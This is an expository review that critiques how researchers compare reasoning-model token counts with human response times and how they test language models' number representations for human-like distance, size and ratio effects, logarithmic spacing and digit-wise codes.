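Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the amount of computation does vary from problem to problem. The usual measure is the number of tokens in those steps, T, with the rule

log(response time) = a + b × log T

Using token counts to measure a model's effort assumes that the two correspond. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by giving people and reasoning models the same problems. They counted tokens instead of measuring processing time because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

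Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared the number of tokens that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote with human response times on seven tasks, including arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words. Within a task, the two measures correlated at 0.57 on average. Across tasks the correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only seven task averages.

Sixty people answered 168 arithmetic problems and got about 96% right when the problems were written in digits and 95% when written in words. These problems were the least demanding for both people and models. Across the seven tasks, including arithmetic, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

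Hu and Wang looked at the arithmetic problems more closely with two sizes of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version, which also took people longer. But the 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings of reasoning effort, and the setting barely changed the number of tokens on arithmetic.

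Three numbers take more tokens to write down than two, so some of these matches between models and people are not very informative. Carrying is a better test, because 27 + 45 requires a carry but is no longer than 23 + 45. People took significantly longer on problems with carries when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words, and the larger GPT-OSS model showed the same pattern in its token counts.

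Question length matters in other tasks too. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), it correlated with human response times at 0.67, and the researchers had to control for it before comparing people with models.

Models can also write long reasoning out of habit, and Vankov and colleagues object that GPT-OSS does this even for 2 + 2. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, examined models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written steps. These models' token counts correlated with the time people took at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary instruction-tuned models reached 0.53 when a prompt told them to think step by step. Much of the correlation may therefore arise without special training in reasoning, because harder problems take more words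 to work through.

Models and people can show opposite patterns within a problem even when their measurements correlate across problems. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data in which models wrote more on visual puzzles that took people longer. On the same puzzle, however, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models wrote more when they failed. One explanation is that people sometimes give up early, whereas models keep writing. The contrast was less clear in a relational reasoning task.

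The closest parallel to a distance effect comes from a task without numbers. Davidson had 1,854 people and six reasoning models decide which of two social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer and the models generated 51% to 306% more tokens. Close comparisons therefore required more effort from both, but this does not show that either placed the posts on anything like a number line.

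### Two rules that disagree

The choice of rule can decide the result. For example, a hypothetical model could store each number n as two values, (n, 3). The first value forms an evenly spaced number line, while the second is the same for every number and might mark the token as a digit. To name the larger number, the model uses each number's first value as the logit for that answer, so the gap between the logits equals the difference between the numbers.

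| Pair | Cosine similarity | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| (1,9) | 0.600 | 8 |
| (1,2) | 0.965 | 1 |
| (5,8) | 0.984 | 3 |
| (8,9) | 0.999 | 1 |

Under the cosine rule, greater similarity means a slower response, so (5,8) should be harder than (1,2), as the ratio effect predicts for ratios of 1.6 and 2. The logit rule gives the opposite order, because a wider gap means a faster response. The cosine rule also gives a size effect, with (8,9) harder than (1,2), while the logit rule makes those pairs equally hard. The distance effect is the only one of the three effects that appears under both rules.

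Two researchers studying the same model could therefore report different number lines, one compressed and human-like and the other evenly spaced. The apparent compression comes from the constant 3. As n grows, the first value dominates and the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so large numbers look bunched together.

In this example the logit gap is the better guide to how the model compares numbers, because the example specifies how the model picks an answer. With a real model, researchers have to find out how it does so. Preferring the cosine rule because its results look more human would be circular, since the question is whether the model is human-like.

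### Testing a link

A better reason to trust a link is that it predicts how long people take on individual items, since averages are much easier to predict. In Davidson's study, the correlation between tokens and response times was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 after averaging over each combination of slurs. Averaging removes noise, but can also remove details that distinguish one explanation from another. If researchers average digit pairs by distance, only eight points remain, and almost any measure that puts the digits in order will fit them well. Individual pairs are harder to fit because human response times for them are less regular.

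Researchers should also test a link on items they did not use to find it. A researcher who tries seven measures on each of 12 layers has 84 possible links, and about four of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Researchers can instead choose the measure and layer using the digits 1 to 9, then test that choice on two-digit numbers.

Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, tested whether a measurement inside a language model predicts how long people take to read each word. Mamba is a type of language model that computes a step size for each word, which controls how far the word changes the model's memory. The researchers treated this step size as processing time and tested it on words they had not used to fit its link to reading times. Step sizes from the best layer explained 22% of the variation in reading times in one dataset,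 about as much as a standard predictor based on how unexpected each word is. But a measurement can predict reading times for new words and still add very little to simpler predictors. In a smaller Mamba model, adding the best layer's step sizes to simple facts such as word length and frequency raised the variation explained only from 49% to 50%.

People's consistency limits how well any theory can predict their behaviour. If their response times for the same pairs vary a lot, even a perfect theory will correlate poorly with those times. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, from how well people predict one another. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, compared how well the average participant and a language model each predicted a held-out person's answers.

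Another method is to divide the participants into two halves and correlate their average times. Suppose the correlation is r = 0.6. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the whole group's averages:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75

A perfect predictor would then correlate with those averages at √0.75, or about 0.87. A model measure with a correlation of 0.57 would explain 0.57² / 0.75, or 43%, of the explainable variation. If people agreed almost perfectly, a measure with the same correlation would explain only about a third of it.

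For digits, a model's internal measure also has to be tested against simple arithmetic. Moyer and Landauer's ratio formula accounts for 88% of the variation in Krajcsi and colleagues' average response times. That leaves at most 12% for the model's measure to explain, and some of that is probably noise.

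## Distance, size and ratio effects in number vectors

The search for human number effects in language models largely began with *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, the source of the cosine rule. Raj Sanjay Shah, Sashank Varma and three colleagues at Georgia Tech suspected that the statistics of ordinary language contain a mental number line. If so, a system could learn one from text, and there would be less need to suppose that special circuitry evolved for it.

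### Six models and nine numbers

The researchers chose six models that were popular at the time: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2, T5 and BART. Each has 110 to 140 million parameters, very small by current standards. Their training tasks differ. For example, GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token from the earlier ones, while BERT was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

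Each model received the numbers 1 to 9 as digits, as lowercase words ("three") and as capitalised words ("Three"). The researchers recorded the hidden state for each number at each of 12 layers, then computed the cosine similarity of every pair. They never asked a model to pick the larger number.

They turned these similarities into three scores, each of them the share of variation (R²) that a simple line or curve explains:

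- For the distance effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs at the same distance and fitted a straight line to the eight averages.
- For the size effect, they averaged all pairs with the same smaller number and again fitted a straight line.
- For the ratio effect, they fitted the curve a·e^(−bx) + c, where x is the larger number divided by the smaller.

They also rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 so they could compare models. The table gives the mean scores across models and layers.

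| Format | Distance | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.808 |
| Lowercase words | 0.941 | 0.596 | 0.779 |
| Capitalised words | 0.946 | 0.519 | 0.793 |

The distance effect appeared in every model and at every layer, though it weakened slightly from 0.963 at the first layer to 0.914 at the last. The size effect was strong only for digits, except in BERT, which scored about 0.80 with number words too. GPT-2, for example, scored 0.85 with digits but only 0.43 and 0.33 with the two kinds of number words. The researchers concluded that the models had learned the distance and ratio effects, but the size effect only for digits.

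Larger versions of the same models, with 335 to 406 million parameters, did not match human patterns any more closely. Their mean ratio score was 0.73, and their size score for digits fell to 0.68.

The researchers also looked for the number line itself using multidimensional scaling, which finds the positions on a line that best reproduce the dissimilarities between all the pairs. They correlated these positions with the logarithms of 1 to 9. The average correlation was 0.56. It was highest for GPT-2 with digits, at 0.83, and negative in BERT's last layer.

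In GPT-2, the number 2 lay too far to the right of 1, and 9 lay very far from 8. Across the six models, 9 was on average the furthest from its place on the logarithmic line, followed by 2. The researchers note that 2 has a special status even in languages with very few number words, and that 9 is common in bargain prices. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result, and 5 and 7 were nearly as far out of place as 2.

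The study's abstract calls the representations "surprisingly human-like", but in their list of limitations the researchers say they "do not suggest models actually are humanlike in how they process numbers." They add that each effect might need its own linking hypothesis.

### What an evenly spaced line would score

How strongly a distance score of 0.95 supports a human-like number line depends on what other arrangements would score. The calculation below, which is not from the study, applies the study's measures to the numbers 1 to 9 placed on an evenly spaced line and on a logarithmic one. It assumes that similarity falls in proportion to the gap between two numbers.

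| Measure | Even line | Logarithmic line | Six models, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Size score | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Ratio score | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with logarithms | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The distance score is nearly the same for the even and logarithmic lines. This is expected for the even line, where similarity depends only on distance. On the logarithmic line, the gap between 1 and 2 is much wider than the gap between 8 and 9, but averaging all the pairs at each distance hides this difference.

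The size score is more troubling. An even line has no size effect, yet it scores a perfect 1.00. The reason is that the score pools pairs at different distances. The number 1 is the smaller member of eight pairs, from (1,2) to (1,9), and their average distance is 4.5. The number 8 is the smaller member of only one pair, (8,9), whose distance is 1. For a smaller number m, the distances run from 1 to 9 − m, so

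average distance = (1 + (9 − m)) / 2 = (10 − m) / 2

Each step up in m lowers the average distance by half a unit. Average similarity therefore rises linearly as the numbers get larger, which is what the score measures as a size effect.

The study defines the size effect as a difference between pairs at the same distance, but it describes no correction for distance in the analysis. Unless the code includes a correction that the text omits, the size score cannot distinguish a logarithmically compressed number line from an evenly spaced one. If anything, the evenly spaced line would score higher, because the score measures how well a straight line fits the averages, and the compressed line's averages follow a curve.

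This also affects the negative result, the low size scores for number words. An evenly spaced line would have scored 1.00, so the low scores don't show that the words are evenly spaced. The words must depart from both lines in some other way, which averaging by distance hides.

Only the ratio score clearly distinguishes a logarithmic line from an evenly spaced one, and the models' score of 0.81 falls between the two, which is some evidence for compression. However, GPT-2's ratio score for digits was 0.68, slightly below that of an evenly spaced line, even though its digits best matched the logarithmic positions. That match is weak evidence of compression, because evenly spaced positions already have a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithms. The models' correlation is much lower, which suggests that their vectors, when reduced to one dimension, often don't form a clear line of either kind.

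### Pairs with the same ratio

Distance and ratio are closely related among small numbers. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports that, across the 36 pairs of numbers from 1 to 9, the difference between two numbers correlates at −0.843 with the smaller divided by the larger. A measure that follows only one of them will therefore appear to follow both.

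A better test compares pairs with the same ratio but different distances. The pairs (1,2), (2,4), (3,6) and (4,8) all have a ratio of 2, while their distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. All four pairs should be equally similar if the numbers lie on a logarithmic line, whereas similarity should fall steadily from the first pair to the last if the numbers are evenly spaced. The pairs (2,3), (4,6) and (6,9) allow the same test at a ratio of 1.5, and (1,3), (2,6) and (3,9) at a ratio of 3.

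The reverse test holds distance constant and varies the ratio, using pairs from (1,2) to (8,9). It tests for the size effect as psychologists define it, which only the logarithmic number line predicts. Researchers could compute the effect from similarities they already have.

Nine numbers provide little data for either test. Six of the ten equal-ratio pairs above contain a 2 or a 9, the two numbers that were furthest out of place. Parity may also affect the results, because both numbers in (2,4) and (4,8) are even, which may make their vectors more alike and hide the fall in similarity that an evenly spaced line predicts. Larger numbers would supply many more usable pairs, such as (10,20) and (40,80), if models arrange them the same way as single digits.

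### Newer models and the course of training

*Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma, 2024) applies the same measures to 22 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. The researchers could not run the numeric tests on GPT-4 or Gemini because the tests need hidden states, which the developers of those models do not release.

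The scores were lower than in the 2023 study, averaging 0.83 for distance, 0.42 for size and 0.55 for ratio across the 22 models, so Shah and colleagues describe the ratio effect as weak. An evenly spaced line would get a ratio score of about 0.72. Only three models clearly exceeded that, the highest being Falcon-7B at 0.84. The evidence for a compressed line therefore became weaker as the group tested more models.

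Model size made no consistent difference to the scores. Among the Qwen models, the one with 14 billion parameters had a lower distance score (0.78) than the one with 0.5 billion (0.83). Instruction tuning may make some difference, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern. The ratio score rose from 0.63 in the base version of Llama-3-8B to 0.75 in the tuned version, and from 0.23 to 0.54 in Mistral-7B, but Mistral's size score fell.

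The study also shows that rescaling can hide how little the similarities vary. In Mistral-7B, the similarities across all pairs spanned a range of about 0.001, compared with 0.286 in Falcon-7B. After rescaling, both sets run from 0 to 1 and look equally spread out. Mistral-7B may still use such small differences, but nearly everything in its number vectors is common to all nine numbers, so cosine similarity is a poor way to study the small part that differs.

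To follow the effects during training, the researchers used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same 286 billion tokens in the same order. Their developers saved 154 snapshots, or checkpoints, of each model, which gave the researchers 1,232 in total.

Early in training, the models showed little sign of the effects. The scores then rose during a window that, across all the study's tasks, fell between about 100 million and 20 billion tokens, or at most 7% of the way through training. After the window, the numeric scores became unstable, while scores on grammar and on reasoning puzzles kept improving. Shah and colleagues suggest that later training improves a model's predictions without making it more like a person.

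That explanation fits the data, but the score may also fluctuate after its early rise simply because it is a noisy measure of something the model learned once and kept. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers also acknowledge that the timing could be an artefact of the order of the training data, which was the same for every model.

The comparison with child development also provides little evidence about numbers. The study argues that models, like children, acquire grammar before they get good at reasoning puzzles. It does not compare the growth of the models' distance effect with the distance effect in children of different ages.

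The number vectors also became more similar to one another during training, which conflicts with the cosine rule. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models were learning to tell numbers apart, but under their own linking hypothesis, greater similarity makes numbers harder to tell apart. A more natural reading is that the models were learning to group numbers as a category, since number words also became more similar to each other than to other words.

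### Numbers in sentences

The 2023 study used isolated numbers, but models normally process numbers in sentences. Hu and colleagues, who include Varma, therefore used sentences about different numerical tasks. Some concerned quantity, comparison, addition or multiplication, and others concerned the next or previous number, or whether a number is odd or prime. The four base models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with further training on mathematical text.

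The researchers report that the distance and ratio effects fitted almost perfectly across the tasks in both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math. BERT also showed a stable size effect, but in Qwen2.5-Math this effect depended on the sentence. It appeared in sentences such as "A number bigger than two is three" and "The number after two is three", but not in the corresponding sentences about lower numbers or the number before.

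Hu and colleagues measured the size effect by relating similarity to the smaller number in each pair, and also describe no control for distance. Even without averaging, numbers spaced evenly on a line produce a correlation of 0.50 across the 36 pairs, which would pass an ordinary significance test, and logarithmic spacing produces 0.79. Neither spacing explains the absence of the effect, so the tasks where Qwen2.5-Math lacked it are more informative than those where it appeared.

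Hu and colleagues suggest that, in the mathematical model, the logic of each task takes priority over a general sense of magnitude. A simpler possibility is that the difference between tasks comes partly from the other number in each sentence. In "The number after two is three", the model processes "two" before "three", so the hidden state for "three" may contain some information about "two". Sentences about the previous number have a larger number in that earlier position.

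People's size effect also depends on the question, but in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Banks and colleagues, the effect was stronger when people picked the smaller number, while in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared only for "bigger". This suggests, but only tentatively, that the model differs from people in this respect, because the model completed sentences while people chose between two digits.

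Hu and colleagues mainly claim that the relations between numbers stay the same even when the vectors change with the task. They tested this with Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to match another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010. It rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers' identities.

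The gap is too large to be chance, although the researchers left out the tasks on odd and prime numbers, which had a different structure. But a stable arrangement isn't necessarily human-like, since numbers evenly spaced along a line would also keep the same arrangement across tasks. Part of the stability may have nothing to do with number, because the token "3" starts from the same embedding in every sentence. Repeating the analysis with nine animal names would show how much agreement to expect from any nine words.

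The vectors for different tasks mostly lay along different directions. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another, and reached 36% to 42% for the next-number and previous-number tasks. But a linear transformation could usually align the vectors for two tasks closely, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90. The pattern was somewhat similar for digits and number words, which occupied separate regions but had nearly parallel layouts. The models do not seem to store what they have learned about number order in one part of the vector space that all tasks and formats share.

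Hu and colleagues then measured how separately Qwen2.5-Math represents magnitude and other properties of numbers. They used regression to find the direction along which magnitude increases. For parity, they took the direction from the average vector for odd numbers to the average for even ones. The angle between the two directions was 88.8°, nearly a right angle, so moving a vector along one hardly changes its position along the other. The same method gave an angle of 68.8° between magnitude and primality.

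These angles are roughly what we would expect from the average size of the numbers in each group. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones, so the parity direction should have almost no component along the magnitude direction. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25, while the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75, so in any model with a magnitude direction, the primality direction would have some component along it. Two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly always close to perpendicular.

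The result still matters for the choice of measure, because if a model stores magnitude and parity along separate directions, a researcher can examine how numbers are spaced along the magnitude direction alone.

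## Whether models space numbers logarithmically, evenly or digit by digit

The digits 1 to 9 give too few pairs to settle how a model spaces numbers, so other researchers have looked at larger numbers, with results that appear to conflict. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) found that the gaps between numbers shrink as the numbers grow, roughly as on a logarithmic line. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) showed that a linear probe could read values from hidden states, which others have taken as a sign of even spacing. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a separate circular code for each digit and no precise code for the whole number.

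Much of the conflict disappears once we look at what each group measured, and on which numbers.

### Numbers near powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 families. Their method has five steps:

1. They took numbers in groups. The first runs from 1 to 20, and the later ones lie around powers of ten: 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and so on.
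2. They put each number x into a prompt of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", where a, b and c are other numbers. They kept the cases in which the model went on to repeat x, and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign.
3. They projected the hidden states onto a single line, so that each number had one position.
4. They computed the rank correlation ρ between the numbers and their positions. It is 1 if the line keeps the numbers in perfect order.
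5. They averaged the positions within each group and fitted the gaps between neighbouring averages with α·βⁱ, where i counts the groups.

The last step gives the scaling index β. The numbers in each group are about ten times as large as those in the group before. On a logarithmic line the gaps between groups are equal, so β is 1. On an evenly spaced line each gap is ten times the previous one, so β is 10. For values in between, the position of a number n grows roughly as n raised to the power log₁₀ β, so a β of 2 means growth of roughly n^0.3. A β below 1 means more compression than on a logarithmic line.

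The researchers used two methods for step 3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, without using the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that varies most closely with a target, here the numbers themselves. For each model, the table gives the layer where the line explained the most variance.

| Model | ρ, PCA | β, PCA | ρ, PLS | β, PLS |
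|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |

With PCA, five of the six models kept the numbers nearly in order, with a β between 0.54 and 1.33. LLaMA-3.1-8B's β looks logarithmic, but its ρ was only 0.41, so its numbers were too poorly ordered for β to tell us much about their spacing.

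PLS gave a higher β for every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more because PLS distorts the spacing by pulling the line towards its target. Their explanation is reasonable, because the largest group lies so far beyond the others that matching the raw values mostly means separating that group from the rest. Mistral-7B's β of 14.87 is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28. The other five values are well below 10, so even PLS shows compression in those models, though less than a logarithm would give.

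PCA is not neutral either, because the direction of greatest variation may have little to do with magnitude. This seems to be true of LLaMA-3.1-8B, in which PLS found a direction that orders numbers well, at a different layer.

### Magnitude or number of digits?

The main objection to this design is that a number's logarithm and its digit count are almost the same variable when the groups lie at powers of ten. Suppose a model stored only a number's digit count, so that 20 and 90 looked identical. The first four groups average 1.55, 2.53, 3.53 and 4.53 digits. The gaps are nearly equal, so this model would have a β of about 1.01. Its ρ over the same four groups would be about 0.97. By this calculation, which is not in the study, a model with no number line would score as well as the best model in the table.

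Comparing numbers within a group could separate the two explanations. For example, 99 and 101 belong to the same group but have different numbers of digits, so a logarithmic line puts them close together while a digit-count code puts them apart. Averaging each group hides this difference. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports warping at boundaries where the digit count changes.

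To check for this problem, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with strings of random letters whose lengths matched the numbers' token counts. They ranked the strings by reading each as a base-26 number. With PCA, ρ for the letters was 0.89 in both Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, and between 0.11 and 0.57 in the other models. With PLS, it was at least 0.81 in all six models. Random letters have no magnitude, so the order must come largely from length.

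They reply that a single line, found with PCA, accounts for 31% to 60% of the variance in the hidden states for numbers, but only 16% to 24% for letters. They conclude that numbers, unlike letters, naturally fall along a line.

The difference is real, but the comparison favours numbers. Numbers from 981 to 1,020 share most of their leading digits, while random four-letter strings share only their length. The letters add unrelated variation, so any one line can explain a smaller share of the total variation, even if the model represents length equally strongly in both cases. Strings of digits that aren't quantities, such as phone numbers, would be a fairer control. So would numbers from 1,000 to 9,999, which all have the same length.

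A further experiment came closer to this by asking models for the birth years of celebrities, most of which have four digits. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, ρ was 0.84 and β was 0.50, while in LLaMA-3.2-1B ρ was only 0.03. These results do little to show how the models space numbers. The groups no longer lay at powers of ten, so a β of 1 no longer means logarithmic spacing, and over a few centuries of birth years, logarithmic and even spacing are almost the same.

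*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* provides better evidence because it uses 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, many of which have the same number of digits. The numbers' logarithms explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between hidden states, while their digit counts explained 8% to 15%. Digit count probably inflates the result of AlQuabeh and colleagues without explaining all the compression in models.

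### Reading values with a linear probe

Zhu and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last digit of a number. The probes' predictions correlated very highly with the correct values at every layer.

The word "linear" in the title has caused some confusion. The probes predicted log₂(x) rather than x because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable regression. If such a probe succeeds, it has found a direction along which the numbers are spaced logarithmically. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* treats the study as evidence for a linear encoding and then reconciles it with logarithmic spacing, although the study's result was already largely consistent with that spacing.

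The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because digit count alone explains about 99% of the variance in log₂(x) in a sample like this one. Numbers with 2 to 10 digits span nine orders of magnitude, while numbers of the same length differ by less than a factor of ten. A probe that recovered only digit count would have an R² of about 0.99, but its estimates would typically be off by a factor of almost two.

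In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe's predictions looked much like that, with flat bands for numbers of the same length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the real one, and these did worse. So the hidden states contain information about a number's value beyond its length. But the probes placed fewer than half of the numbers within 1% of their true value at every layer, and more flexible, nonlinear probes did no better.

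Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, weakened the link between a number's size and its written length by mixing ordinary numerals with scientific notation, so the same value could appear as 570 or 5.7 × 10². In Mistral-7B, a single linear probe predicted the logarithm of both kinds, with a median error of about 2.3%. An exponent indicates a number's order of magnitude, as length does, but the probe could not achieve an error that small from the order of magnitude alone.

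A probe trained only on ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. The probe trained on both doesn't show that the model has a single number line for the two notations, because it may have combined cues that the model represents separately. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error rose to about 19%.

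### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If it were adding noisy quantities, its errors should cluster around the right answer.

They also asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers below 1,000 that differ in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. The model was therefore slightly less accurate on numbers at least 100 apart than on numbers at most nine apart. A distance effect would have made the closest numbers by far the hardest to compare.

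To find the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained probes to place each digit t on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Researchers fed numbers up to 2,000 to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained probes to recover the decimal digits from the models' internal activations, using 1,800 numbers for training and the other 200 for testing. From the fourth layer on, the probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral. For digits in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so it didn't get its decimal digits from the tokenizer.

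Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses these circles. For a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they moved the hidden state to the opposite side of the circle for the tens digit, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. The same kind of edit along a linear direction representing the number's value worked less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the digit code has some effect on the output, but it leaves most of the output unexplained. Levy and Geva acknowledge that other representations may also exist.

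An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. While Mistral-7B was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the hidden state at one digit of 5678 with the state from the same position in 9999. Replacing the state at the 7 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the number had become 5698. A probe could read the value 999 from the copied state, but only the digit at that position affected the sum.

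Levy and Geva tried to read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions and succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases. This rules out a precise code of that form, but the model could still represent size roughly. A probe with a typical error of 2% would be off by about 20 for a number near 1,000, so it would almost never give the exact number.

Digit circles would be a poor basis for human-like comparison. On a circle of ten digits, 9 is next to 0, so 1 and 9 are two steps apart while 1 and 5 are four. If a model compared digits by their distance on the circle, 1 and 9 would be harder to compare than 1 and 5, but people find 1 and 9 easier. If a model has a human-like distance effect for single digits, it must come from something else in the hidden state.

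### Waves shared across models

Circles are one case of a more general wave pattern. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. As the numbers increase, the values in these embeddings tend to rise and fall in regular waves. A probe built from sine and cosine waves identified numbers left out of its training almost perfectly in nearly every model, and did better than linear and logarithmic probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which showed little of the pattern but was still good at arithmetic.

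Kadlčík and colleagues say this contradicts the linear encoding that Zhu and colleagues reported. But they counted a prediction as correct only if it rounded to the exact number. A probe with a 2% error would fail that test on most numbers above 25, even if it ordered them well.

A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), compared the embeddings of eight models and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. It also found the waves in hidden states from ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. A probe trained on one layer of a small Llama model usually worked on the model's other layers, except the first and last.

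Waves can represent both a number's digits and its rough magnitude. A sine and cosine with a period of 10 repeat every ten numbers, so together they place numbers on a circle by units digit. A cosine with a period of 2,000 completes only half a cycle between 0 and 1,000, so it falls throughout that range and can serve as a crude number line. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work that found slow waves used for magnitude and fast ones for parity. A slow wave can order numbers without spacing them logarithmically. This one changes fastest around 500, while a logarithm changes fastest at the low end of the range.

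Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in all the different language models they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. The waves presumably arise because people write round numbers more often than others.

Number embeddings can contain a strong wave with a period of 10 without letting a linear probe identify a number's last digit. Researchers trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens, then tested such a probe on them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older design, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's. The LSTM's embeddings varied so much in other ways that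 numbers with different last digits overlapped.

The training text also mattered. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the transformer still developed the waves, but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between documents, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words, the score fell to 29. Number frequencies alone are thus enough to produce visible waves, but a model needs to see numbers in context to learn a code from which a probe can read the last digit.

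Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how context could do this. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and the researchers prove that this regularity produces circles and smooth curves in word embeddings. If numbers follow the same rule, that would help explain the waves but not logarithmic compression, since the rule depends on differences, not ratios.

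### Why a good probe does not fix the format

Over a narrow range, a linear probe fits logarithmically spaced numbers almost as well as evenly spaced ones. Suppose a model stores each number n as the single value ln n, and a researcher trains a linear probe to predict n from it. On the numbers from 50 to 100, the best straight line predicts 47 for 50, 76 for 75 and 97 for 100, with an R² of 0.99. The researcher might well conclude that the model spaces numbers evenly. The best line for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has an R² of only 0.76, and the relationship is obviously curved.

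A probe can also recover a value that the model never stored. If a hidden state holds the hundreds, tens and units digits as three separate values h, t and u, a linear probe can compute

n = 100h + 10t + u

and predict every number perfectly. The number line is then in the probe's weights and not in the model. With each digit on a circle instead, the same kind of probe would explain about 63% of the variance in n, which is still enough to look like a noisy number line.

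Even when a model contains a number line, a probe may miss the direction the model uses. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a very small model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. The model's comparisons relied mainly on a single direction in its embeddings. A linear probe predicted the numbers with an R² of 0.98, but the probe's direction was about 78° from the one the model used.

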